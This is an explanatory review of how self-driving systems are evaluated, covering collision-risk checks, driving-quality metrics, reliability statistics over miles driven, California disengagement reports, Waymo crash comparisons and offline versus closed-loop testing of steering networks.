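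In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how reliably a self-driving system's mistakes can be detected from its own perception of the road. They studied four end-to-end planners, which are neural networks that turn sensor data into a planned path. A simple check compared each plan with the planner's own predictions of where other road users would be. Recorded drives supplied the road users' true positions, and a plan counted as a collision if it came within one metre of one of them. Between 7% and 8% of plans met this definition.

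The next table shows what share of the check's flags were correct when it caught 30% of these collisions and when it caught 70%. The likelihood ratios follow from those shares and each planner's collision rate.

| Planner | Correct flags at 30% sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | Correct flags at 70% sensitivity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 57% | 15 | 19% | 2.7 |
| VAD | 72% | 30 | 11% | 1.5 |
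| GenAD | 71% | 30 | 15% | 2.1 |
| SparseDrive | 77% | 42 | 15% | 2.2 |

When the planner's predictions showed an overlap, the flag was strong evidence of a collision. But the check scored every other plan zero, and many of the collisions were among those plans. To catch 70% of collisions, testers would have to flag some of those plans at random, so most of the extra flags would be false. Some of the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for UniAD's 19% runs from 11% to 64%. Xiong and colleagues also trained a monitor that uses the planner's internal signals, and 37% to 43% of its flags were correct when it caught 70% of collisions.

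Testers can address this by measuring positions independently of the system under test. A simulator does this automatically, and *HERMES* lists video, drones and laser scanners as other sources of vehicle paths. These instruments also have blind spots, but they are less likely to miss the same lorry for the same reason as the system under test.

### Do the human measures carry over?

Jahangirova and colleagues tested whether measures from research on human drivers also describe how a neural network drives. Developers mostly reported miles driven and human interventions, while researchers often measured how far the steering differed from recorded data or looked only for crashes and cars leaving the road. A crash count is zero for both a smooth drive and a clumsy one that happens to end safely.

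A database search returned 4,582 papers. After filtering by type and field and removing duplicates, the reviewers read 2,270 abstracts and judged 452 papers relevant. They extracted 784 uses of driving measures from 43 of those abstracts and 238 full texts, then reduced them to 126 distinct metrics.

They then cut the list to 26. Their simulator, made by the online school Udacity, had one car on an otherwise empty road, so they dropped headway, time to collision, distance to pedestrians, lane changes and responses to traffic signs. They also dropped steering reversals, which need a set angle, and metrics that appeared in only one paper. They made these cuts before anyone rated any driving. The 26 metrics are therefore mainly those that the simulator could measure, although the paper's abstract describes them as the ones that best matched human judgement.

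DAVE-2, a network from Nvidia that steers from camera images, drove three tracks, as did deliberately degraded versions of it. The team cut the recordings into clips of 10 to 15 seconds and asked 63 licensed drivers from among their own contacts to rate them from 1 (very low quality) to 5 (excellent). Each questionnaire had about five respondents on average. Their agreement was only fair on the usual statistical scale, and the team discarded two questionnaires on which it was worse, leaving 96 clips.

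The table shows how some of the metrics correlated with the average rating. A negative number means that raters tended to give lower ratings when the metric was higher, and "ns" marks correlations that were not statistically significant.

| Metric | Lake Track | Jungle Track | Mountain Track | All tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from lane centre | −0.75 | −0.43 | −0.69 | −0.64 |
| Number of line crossings | −0.39 | −0.56 | −0.75 | −0.54 |
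| Variation in braking | −0.44 | −0.57 | −0.17 (ns) | −0.34 |
| Variation in lane position | −0.60 | −0.06 (ns) | −0.37 | +0.38 |
| Mean steering angle | −0.55 | +0.47 | +0.11 (ns) | −0.03 (ns) |
| Mean speed | −0.19 (ns) | +0.23 (ns) | +0.32 | +0.08 (ns) |

Distance from the lane centre and line crossings had the most consistent correlations with ratings, with the same sign on every track. Clips with a higher mean steering angle got worse ratings on the gentle Lake Track but better ratings on the narrow, twisting Jungle Track. Variation in lane position, the usual measure for human drivers, correlated negatively with ratings on each track but positively for all three together, which could be a misprint or a result of differences between the tracks.

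Jahangirova and colleagues report that 25 of the 26 metrics correlated with the ratings on at least one track. The exception was maximum speed, which the simulator capped. Requiring a correlation on only one track is lenient, since a metric unrelated to the ratings has about a 14% chance of meeting that criterion when tested on three tracks. Thirteen metrics correlated with the ratings when the team pooled the tracks. Luck cannot explain the overall pattern, though, because 38 of the 78 tests on individual tracks were significant and chance alone would produce about four.

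### Catching deliberately damaged drivers

The second half of the study used mutation analysis, a way to measure how well a test detects defects. Engineers make copies of a program, called mutants, each with a deliberate defect, and count how many the test can distinguish from the original. A test that misses most mutants would probably miss real defects too.

For a neural network, the defect can be a change to a small share of its weights. Jahangirova and colleagues made 50 mutants of DAVE-2 and 50 of another steering network, Chauffeur, and had them all drive the Lake Track. They removed the 39 that crashed or crossed a line, because those failures were easy to detect, which left 28 DAVE-2 mutants and 33 Chauffeur mutants.

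The test oracle had a threshold for each metric and raised an alarm in any section of track where at least one metric crossed its threshold. The team set the thresholds using DAVE-2 and its mutants, then applied them unchanged to Chauffeur. This test was stricter than the one Lewicki and colleagues gave their gear metrics, because the thresholds had to work on a network that had not been used to set them.

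In the best configurations, the oracle detected 73% to 100% of the Chauffeur mutants, with false alarms in 0% to 7% of track sections. Seven metrics together detected 24 of the 33 mutants with no false alarms. Two metrics, variation in braking and the greatest distance from the lane centre, detected all 33 with false alarms in 7% of sections. Variation in braking alone detected only one mutant.

The detection and false-alarm rates are not directly comparable. A mutant counted as detected if it set off an alarm anywhere on the lap, but the false-alarm rate is the share of track sections with an alarm. The 7% means that the undamaged Chauffeur set off alarms in two of about 28 sections, so it would have counted as faulty under the rule for mutants. A tester using a single lap to decide whether a network was damaged would have flagged every mutant and the undamaged network, which gives a likelihood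 ratio of 1. The result with no false alarms does not have this problem, but it comes from only one undamaged network.

The best configurations were also selected from 28. Among the others, detection rates fell as low as 3% and false alarm rates reached 43%. Someone testing a new car would not know in advance which configuration to use.

The study supports only the conclusion that measures of lane-keeping can reveal clumsy lane-keeping, even in a network other than the one used to set the thresholds. It did not test anything involving other road users, and a car can stay in the centre of its lane while running a red light. The mutants may also be easier to detect than real failures, because damage to a network's weights can affect its steering all the way round a track, whereas a well-trained system might drive smoothly for hours and then fail to detect a pedestrian.

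It is also unclear how well simulator results apply to real roads. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of research comparing simulated and real-world driving, counted 96 studies that compared driving behaviour or paths but only 34 that compared safety outcomes. Another 23 reported no metric.

### Rules written over signals

A threshold applies to one reading at a time, but many requirements concern the order and timing of events, such as a car slowing down within two seconds of entering a school zone. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for writing such rules about recorded quantities. Its operators include "always", "eventually" and "until", which can have time limits.

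A computer can check a recording against the rule and also calculate a robustness value, which shows by how much the car kept or broke it. The calculation works as follows:

- For a single requirement at one moment, such as "the distance is at least 5 m", robustness is the distance minus 5.
- For "always", it is the smallest of these values over the period.
- For "eventually", it is the largest.
- For two requirements joined by "and", it is the smaller of the two, and for "or" it is the larger.

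Suppose a car must always stay at least 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead, and it records distances of 12, 8, 6 and 9 metres. The margins are 7, 3, 1 and 4 metres, so the robustness, which is the smallest margin, is 1 metre. The car kept the rule, and would still have kept it if each reading had overstated the distance by up to a metre. If the third reading had been 4 metres, the robustness would have been −1 metre, and the car would have broken the rule.

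A robustness value is more useful than a pass or fail because testers can rank runs that all passed, and a search program can alter a scenario step by step to push the value below zero. The value covers only the recorded moments, so a car closing at 5 m/s with one reading per second could break the rule between readings. Rules that combine metres with seconds also need a common scale, because otherwise the smaller number may reflect the units more than the danger.

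Such rules suit physical quantities because a small change in distance or speed usually means a small change in danger. The requirement "recognise the pedestrian" has no such scale. Testers could require that, within one second of a pedestrian coming into view, the car's object list contain a pedestrian close to her true position. They would need ground truth to check this and would have to define "close". Kaul and colleagues accept a detection within two metres of the true position, so an error of 2.1 metres counts as a missed object, even though they admit that a real planner might cope with it.

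The network's label is either right or wrong. Testers could measure the network's confidence instead, for instance by requiring it to stay above 0.5. But a confidence of 0.8 does not mean that the network is 0.3 away from a mistake in any physical sense, because a slight change in the light might reverse the label.

The blind-spot problem returns if the rule uses the car's own detections. A car that detects no pedestrians satisfies the rule "always stay at least 5 m from every detected pedestrian". It can even get the best possible score, because there are no measured distances to limit the robustness value.

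### Checks against crashes and simulated collisions

The strongest evidence for a motion signal would be that it predicts crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hard braking does this on about 165,000 road segments in California and Virginia. The study compared braking events from cars connected to Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes, adjusting for factors such as road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps. Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states. Eighteen times as many segments had braking events as had recorded crashes, so the signal covers roads where crash records are too sparse to be useful.

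The link between hard braking and crashes was much weaker in California, where the model's coefficient for hard braking was 0.02, than in Virginia, where it was 0.23. With so many segments, even a weak association can be statistically significant. The braking data also came from one month in 2025, after most of the crashes.

The comparison was between roads carrying ordinary traffic. It shows that people brake hard more often in dangerous places, such as a busy merge between two Californian freeways where the rate of hard braking was over 70 times the state's freeway average. But that doesn't mean a car that brakes hard more often drives worse. Li and colleagues cite two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes: the two kinds of event should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. A self-driving car's hard braking could fail the first condition,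 since the car may brake for a phantom object, which has little to do with why people crash.

The exercise is hard to repeat for automated cars because crashes are rare. Li and colleagues mention an estimate that confirming the safety of automated driving from crash data alone would take decades. Researchers have therefore turned to simulated collisions.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested an emergency-braking method in 200,000 simulated encounters with a braking vehicle ahead. The method missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. All 75 were slow approaches to a stopped vehicle, in which two standard measures of urgency stayed below their thresholds until contact. At low speed, a car needs very little braking until it is almost touching the obstacle. For example, a car moving at 0.5 m/s can stop within a metre by braking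 at less than 0.2 m/s².

That is a sensitivity of over 99.9%, but only 18 of the encounters needed no braking and ended without a collision, and the method braked in four of them. Eighteen cases are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, so the likelihood ratio is uncertain too. The method did much worse in another 200,000 encounters, in which traffic crossed the car's path. There it braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, or 76%.

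Motion signals can also help testers find failures, even when a separate check determines what counts as a failure. Kim and colleagues built a program that generates driving scenarios in a simulator and keeps making them harder. It scores each drive by subtracting points for hard braking, hard acceleration, sharp turns, loss of grip and close approaches, then develops the scenario with the worst score. A separate oracle reports a failure if the car collides with something, commits a traffic violation or stops for more than a minute without a good reason. The program found 30 new bugs in two driving systems and three in the simulator itself. A misleading motion signal wastes some simulation time in this kind of search, but it cannot by itself cause testers to pass an unsafe car.

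## What do counts of miles, failures and human interventions show?

Testers can also judge a system by how often it fails per hour of operation or mile traveled, which doesn't require measuring how it moves. Engineers have long rated machines this way, and developers of self-driving cars publish similar figures, counting crashes or human interventions as failures.

### Hours between failures

The usual metric for hardware is mean time between failures (MTBF):

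MTBF = total operating time ÷ number of failures

If 50 pumps run for 1,000 hours each and fail ten times in all, their mean time between failures (MTBF) is 5,000 hours. If pumps fail at a constant rate, the chance of running for a time *t* without failing is e^(−*t*/MTBF). About 98% of these pumps would get through a 100-hour job, but only 37% would reach 5,000 hours, so a typical pump would fail before then.

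The figure is a good guide to the future only if the pumps keep the same design, do similar work and fail in ways that somebody notices. A new type of seal or gritty water could change the failure rate. Self-driving cars often break all three assumptions. Developers update the software, routes differ, and some failures go unnoticed, such as when a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb.

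Engineers developing new hardware run a prototype until something breaks, change the design to fix the cause, and resume the test. The mean time between failures (MTBF) should therefore rise during the test, which engineers call reliability growth. In one common model, the total number of failures by time *t* is *a* × *t*^*b*, where *b* is less than 1 if failures are becoming rarer.

Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and time is in hours. The prototype fails ten times in its first 100 hours and ten more times in the next 300. Its average over the 400 hours is one failure every 20 hours, but the slope of the curve at that point gives a current MTBF of 40 hours. If the trend continues, the MTBF will reach 100 hours after 2,500 hours of testing. The forecast assumes that the fixes keep working and the tests stay equally hard.

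### The distance needed to rule out a rare failure

For the worst failures, testers may have nothing to count. They can still work out how high the failure rate could plausibly be. Suppose a car has a probability *r* of a fatal crash in each mile, and that the miles are independent. Its chance of covering *n* miles without a fatal crash is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*rn*). For 95% confidence, testers choose *n* to make this chance 5%:

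e^(−*rn*) = 0.05

*n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to American traffic in *Driving to safety*, written for the research institute RAND. The human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so *r* is 0.0000000109 and *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This result means that cars with a higher death rate than people would have had at most a 5% chance of driving so far without a death. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the cars are at least as safe as people. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

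Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Paddock said in Fortune (2016) that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

Testers may need fewer miles if they already have good reason to trust the car. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) considers a company that aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor starts 90% sure that the company has succeeded, perhaps because a simple, well-verified backup system can stop the car. The method cautiously assumes that if the company has failed, its cars are only just less safe than human drivers, which makes the failure hard to detect.

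The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Roughly doubling the odds in this way takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure has odds of 1 to 9 and needs to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. On the same assumptions, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would raise even odds to about 19 to 1.

The reduction in testing is justified only if there are good reasons for the initial 90% confidence. Testers may have such reasons for a simple backup system, but that confidence will be much harder to justify for an opaque system.

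The calculation also assumes that each mile is an independent test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts this assumption. The doubt is reasonable, because a fleet that covers a million miles by driving the same ten-mile route 100,000 times probably meets far fewer new situations than one that drives a million miles on different roads.

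### What a software update does to the miles

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a strict rule that miles support a reliability claim only if the cars drove them with the same version of the software. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and gets a new version every four weeks. Each version covers 16 million miles before the next update resets the count. If nobody dies in those miles, testers can rule out a death rate above about 19 per 100 million miles, which is 17 times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's example.

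A fatal crash makes the problem worse because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the developer would probably have to change the software afterwards, and the earlier data might no longer describe the cars on the road.

Discarding all the old miles may be too harsh, since a small update might leave most behaviour unchanged. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest keeping them could be justified if a conventional safety system catches most of the learned software's mistakes, because the car's overall failure rate might then stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. But an update can also change which mistakes the safety system has to catch. For larger changes, they extend their method so that an assessor can state how the failure rates of the old and new versions are likely to be related. The old miles then still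 count as evidence, but how much depends on the assessor's belief about that relationship, which itself needs evidence.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, pools miles from all its software releases in most of its safety research. It argues that separating them by release would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. It uses a separate safety assessment to decide whether each new release is ready. This approach is sensible, but the pooled record of past performance cannot by itself show that the latest release is safe.

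### Human interventions in California

A disengagement is a handover of control from the automated system to a human. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to require companies to report disengagements and mileage from their tests on public roads. Disengagements are more common than crashes, so even a small fleet can have enough of them to calculate a rate per mile.

The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for new rules describes the old requirement to report disengagements as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. But a test driver usually decided when to take over, and companies could give their drivers different instructions. If one company tells its drivers to step in whenever they feel uneasy and another tells them to wait, the first will report more disengagements even if their software is identical.

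Companies also choose where to test. Suppose a company's system needs one intervention per 1,000 miles in cities and 0.1 on highways. The company does 80% of its driving in cities in the first year and 20% in the second. A rival's system needs 20% fewer interventions per mile on both kinds of road, but the rival drives mostly in cities.

| | City rate | Highway rate | City share of miles | Overall rate |
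|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, year 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 80% | 0.82 |
| Company A, year 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 20% | 0.28 |
| Company B, year 2 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 80% | 0.66 |

Company A's overall rate falls by two-thirds although its system has not improved. In year 2, its rate is less than half of Company B's, even though Company B has the better system. Separate rates for cities and highways would correct these comparisons, but "city" covers both quiet suburbs and crowded centres, so the same problem can recur within each category.

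Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data can be accurate and useful for monitoring without supporting a comparison between systems. They note that the DMV described the reports as records of each company's activity. The reports left out simulations, private test tracks and driving in other states.

The disengagement rate can fall while danger rises. Zhao and colleagues warn that treating disengagements as a safety metric gives companies an incentive to improve the metric instead of safety. They add that as the software improves, test drivers may trust it more and pay less attention. Suppose a system makes ten dangerous mistakes in 100,000 miles and its drivers catch nine. After an update, it makes five over the same distance, but the drivers have relaxed and catch three. Disengagements have fallen from nine to three, while uncaught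 mistakes have doubled from one to two.

In April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that replace these reports, as it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules require companies to report system failures, hard braking, vehicles that get stuck, miles travelled and a wider range of collisions. Some provisions took effect immediately, and others are being phased in.

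The DMV says it dropped disengagement reports because they did not give meaningful safety insights. Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. Industry had lobbied for the new measure, arguing that the old one led companies to report many routine events.

The narrower definition removes much of the noise, but it may also exclude bad decisions by cars in working order. If a car mistakes floodwater for wet asphalt and the test driver grabs the wheel, the company might count the event only if it regards a bad decision as a malfunction.

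The new rules also require at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. By the earlier formula, if a system drives 50,000 miles without a given type of failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure happens no more than about once every 17,000 miles. A test of that length can screen out a system with frequent problems but provides almost no information about the rate of deaths.

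### Extending the trend

Since software changes during testing, testers might model how the failure rate changes instead of assuming it is constant. Zhao and colleagues fitted several reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports, without relying on any single model. They checked each model's forecasts against what happened next and used its past errors to correct later forecasts. They found that this method could help companies plan their testing. Their 2020 paper argues against using such forecasts directly for safety decisions, because even a good forecast predicts disengagements rather than safety.

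The Department of Defense recommends a broader version in its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems. Testers choose what to count, such as major failures, minor failures, losses of control or incorrect decisions, and plot the results over time. They then fit a statistical curve, much as engineers do for hardware, to estimate when the system will perform well enough. The department calls this an autonomy performance growth curve, and it can also show that a programme is falling behind.

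To count incorrect decisions, testers need a test oracle that recognises them. If testers get better at spotting mistakes halfway through the programme, the curve will show the system getting worse. The curve also omits any mistakes that nobody can recognise.

The Department of Defense says that testers may pick an unsuitable model, estimate its parameters badly or violate its assumptions, and that simple models may not suit complex systems. It adds that most models do not account for changes in the environment. If a programme starts on open ground and later moves into forest, its failure rate could rise even as its vehicles improve. This is the reverse of the Company A example, in which the roads changed.

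Testers can reduce this problem by plotting a separate curve for regression tests, which repeat the same scenarios. But developers may then tune the software to those scenarios, so the curve could rise without the software improving as much in others. As with near-crashes, minor failures help predict rare disasters only if the two have similar causes.

### Crash counts from a large driverless fleet

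Crash counts are much more informative when a fleet has driven many miles without human drivers, the outcome being counted is clearly defined, and a human crash rate is available for similar roads. A safety driver can take over and prevent a crash that the software would have caused, which keeps the software's mistake out of the count.

The newest large comparison comes from Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts the crashes it had to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whoever was at fault. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo then adjusts the benchmark to give more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most.

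A fair comparison also uses matching units. In 2022, the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with the national rate of crashes, rather than of crashed vehicles, would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

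Waymo shows its 95% confidence intervals as error bars on charts. The ranges in this table are approximate. They are based on counts worked out from Waymo's published differences and percentages, with the human benchmark treated as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
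| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, but the intervals do not account for errors in the benchmark. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

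Waymo's total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but the company still does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At the human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's example, the expected number of deaths over that distance is only about three.

### How well the comparison holds up

The human benchmark strongly affects the results for individual cities. Waymo's own injury-crash rate varies fairly little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reported reduction is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the benchmark is much higher in San Francisco.

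The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers first removed duplicates and incidents that did not belong, such as those in which the automation was off. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes across all the companies met this standard. Federal rules had required companies to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park.

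Waymo's driverless cars had 64 police-reportable crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Random variation in those 64 crashes alone puts the reduction between roughly 59% and 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% above the human rate. Injury crashes overall were down 81%, close to the figure from Waymo's own study, which makes the injury result more credible. However, both studies depend on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Lin and colleagues describe this as a tension between access and independence, because the company with the best data also has an interest in the result.

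Another objection is that robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people are inside to get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more serious driverless crashes reported by all operators from 2021 to 2024. Someone was injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. When Jang counted only occupied robotaxis, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. The estimate rests on only 80 crashes with occupied robotaxis and 87 with empty ones, and occupied robotaxis may also drive at different times and places than empty ones.

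Jang measured how often a crash causes injury, not how often cars crash, so the result does not mean that 42% of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes per mile is illusory. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes. Even if the fleet would have had twice as many injury crashes with every car occupied, its injury crash rate would still be about 64% below the benchmark.

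The comparison also uses the average human driver, including people who are drunk or tired or who drive old cars. That baseline is suitable for asking whether replacing current drivers would reduce injuries, but it doesn't show whether the software drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. A 25-million-mile study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo partly addressed this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for recent car models. Waymo reported 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than for those newer cars, and 92% fewer than for human-driven cars overall.

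Most other operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate equivalent rates for them. Jang instead compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage but cannot show whether driverless cars or human drivers crash more often. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large among driverless crashes as among human ones, depending on the definitions. In serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead, whereas for human drivers the two were equally common. Abrupt braking by automated cars could explain some of this difference, because it would cause more drivers to hit them.

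Simple counts of entries in the federal data can also mislead. Waymo records "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recorded a remote operator. A search for "None" in Jang's sample finds 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. Towing is a misleading sign of severity too, because fleets tow barely damaged cars that cannot drive on by themselves. When Jang classed a crash as serious if any vehicle was towed, reversing crashes seemed to make up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

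Operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions and checked the results against other fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The model's classification matched in only seven of them.

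## Does a good test score predict behaviour in use?

Crash counts become informative only after a fleet has driven many millions of miles. Developers have to decide long before then whether a system is fit for the road. For learned systems, they often rely on a score from a test on recorded data, such as how closely a network's steering matches the recorded driver's.

A driving system can score well on a test and still drive badly on the road. Its actions may take the car into situations that the test recording does not contain. The score may also count a trivial mistake and a fatal one equally, or the system may have found a way to score well without doing the task.

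### How small errors add up

How far a steering error moves a car sideways depends on how long the error lasts. In a simple model of a car on a straight road, a small constant error gives

sideways movement ≈ speed² × tan(steering error) × time² ÷ (2 × wheelbase)

where the wheelbase is the distance between the front and rear axles. The time is squared because the error keeps turning the car, so it heads further and further off course.

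Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and its network steers 0.5° too far to the left. If nothing corrects the error, the car moves about 3.3 metres sideways in three seconds, nearly the width of a lane. Another network makes errors of 2° to the left, right, right and left, each lasting a tenth of a second, and then repeats the pattern. These errors cancel out every 0.4 seconds, so the car never strays more than about 3 cm.

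| Steering error | Average size of error | Sideways movement after 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5° left throughout | 0.5° | 3.3 m |
| 2° left, right, right, left, repeated | 2° | 3 cm |
| 2° left, right, repeated | 2° | 44 cm |

The network that leaves its lane has an average error one quarter the size of the other two networks' and an average squared error one sixteenth the size, so a test using either measure would score it as the best of the three. The last two rows have errors of the same size, but simple alternation leaves the car pointing slightly left most of the time, so the car drifts.

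In a recorded-data test, the next image is always the one the original driver saw, regardless of the steering the network proposed. On the road, each error shifts the view. A well-trained network would detect that the car is off-centre and steer back, but a network trained only on images from the middle of the lane may make a larger error next time because the shifted view is unlike its training images. This feedback can make the driving better or worse than the recorded-data score suggests.

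### Recorded drives compared with closed-loop tests

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator. An automated expert controlled the throttle and brakes. The networks differed in their training data, depth and training method, and the team tested each at several stages of training. Every test included 25 trips in a town and weather absent from the network's training data. The team then compared the share of trips each network completed with its steering error on recorded drives.

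The size of the correlation was 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This figure covers only the half of the networks with the lowest steering errors, and leaving out the rest may have weakened the correlation. Even so, three networks with almost identical mean squared errors in the new town, 0.0065 or 0.0066, completed 4%, 36% and 56% of their trips.

An expert driver who stays in lane provides few examples of how to return to it, so the team also recorded drives in which they disturbed the steering. With these drives, the correlation rose to 0.54. It reached 0.77 when the test included images from two side-facing cameras, which show roughly the view from a car pointing the wrong way.

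A different metric also helped. Thresholded relative error, the share of moments at which the steering is off by more than a set fraction of the correct angle, had a correlation of 0.64 with completed trips, even on the basic recordings. The team also tried adding up errors over successive moments, which should reveal a steady drift like the one in the table, but this did not improve the correlation, so drift cannot be the whole explanation. One network crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while another with similar accuracy completed most of its trips. A large mistake at a junction lasts only a moment, so it barely changes the average.

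The 2019 study *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* tested two publicly available steering networks in 50 simulated scenarios, using both recorded data and a closed loop. The two methods gave different results in 44% of scenarios for one network and 34% for the other. In every such case, the network passed on recorded data and failed in the closed loop.

A larger version, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), used three networks and 90 scenarios. A network passed the offline test if its average steering error on recorded data was below 2.5°, and it passed the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

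| Network | Closed-loop failures | Failures flagged by recorded data | Closed-loop passes | Passes flagged by recorded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 36 (47%) | 14 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 15 (21%) | 18 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 23 (30%) | 14 | 1 |

For the three networks together, the recorded-data test had a sensitivity of 33% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 8. That ratio is imprecise because it depends on just two false alarms, but a failure on recorded data was still good evidence of a failure in the closed loop. A pass was very weak evidence of success there, since the networks failed 77% of the closed-loop runs in which they had passed on recorded data, compared with 83% of all closed-loop runs.

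Part of this gap may come from the 2.5° limit. The researchers chose it as the error that would take a car one metre off-centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, which is correct if the car travels in a straight line 2.5° off course. But a steering error keeps turning the car, so if the angle is that of the front wheels, the earlier formula gives a limit of about 0.6°. The researchers report that a limit of 1.25° would still leave many disagreements between the two tests, with the recorded-data test again giving the more favourable results.

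They also looked for conditions in which the two tests agree, so that developers could skip some closed-loop runs. They varied 32 features of the scenarios, such as weather, road shape and lane markings, and used a program to search for rules that predict agreement. No rule was more than 71% accurate, and the rules differed between networks. On curved roads, the tests disagreed in about 95% of scenarios for Autumn but agreed slightly more often than not for Chauffeur, because Chauffeur steered badly in both tests.

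### Newer metrics and driving systems

Later research used harder routes and more capable systems. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 variants of a driving network on 36 routes in CARLA, averaging 1.5 km. They measured the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route the car completes by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The thresholded relative error had a correlation of 0.56 with this score. Another metric that had done well in 2018, which checks only whether the network steers left, right or straight on, had a correlation of 0.22.

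Aich and colleagues improved on older metrics by giving more weight to errors made when the network was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network and seeing how much its output varied. Their metric had a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best older metric, but the team optimised the weights in its formula, which may have inflated the result. In a trial with a small radio-controlled car on longer outdoor routes, a plain average of the control errors correlated better with the driving score than the weighted version did.

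NAVSIM is a benchmark that replaces the comparison with a human driver. It takes a moment from a recorded drive, lets the system plan the next four seconds, and scores the plan:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) ÷ 12

Each term is a score, and the first two multiply everything else, so a plan that causes a collision scores little or nothing however comfortable it is. NAVSIM is still a recorded-data test because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

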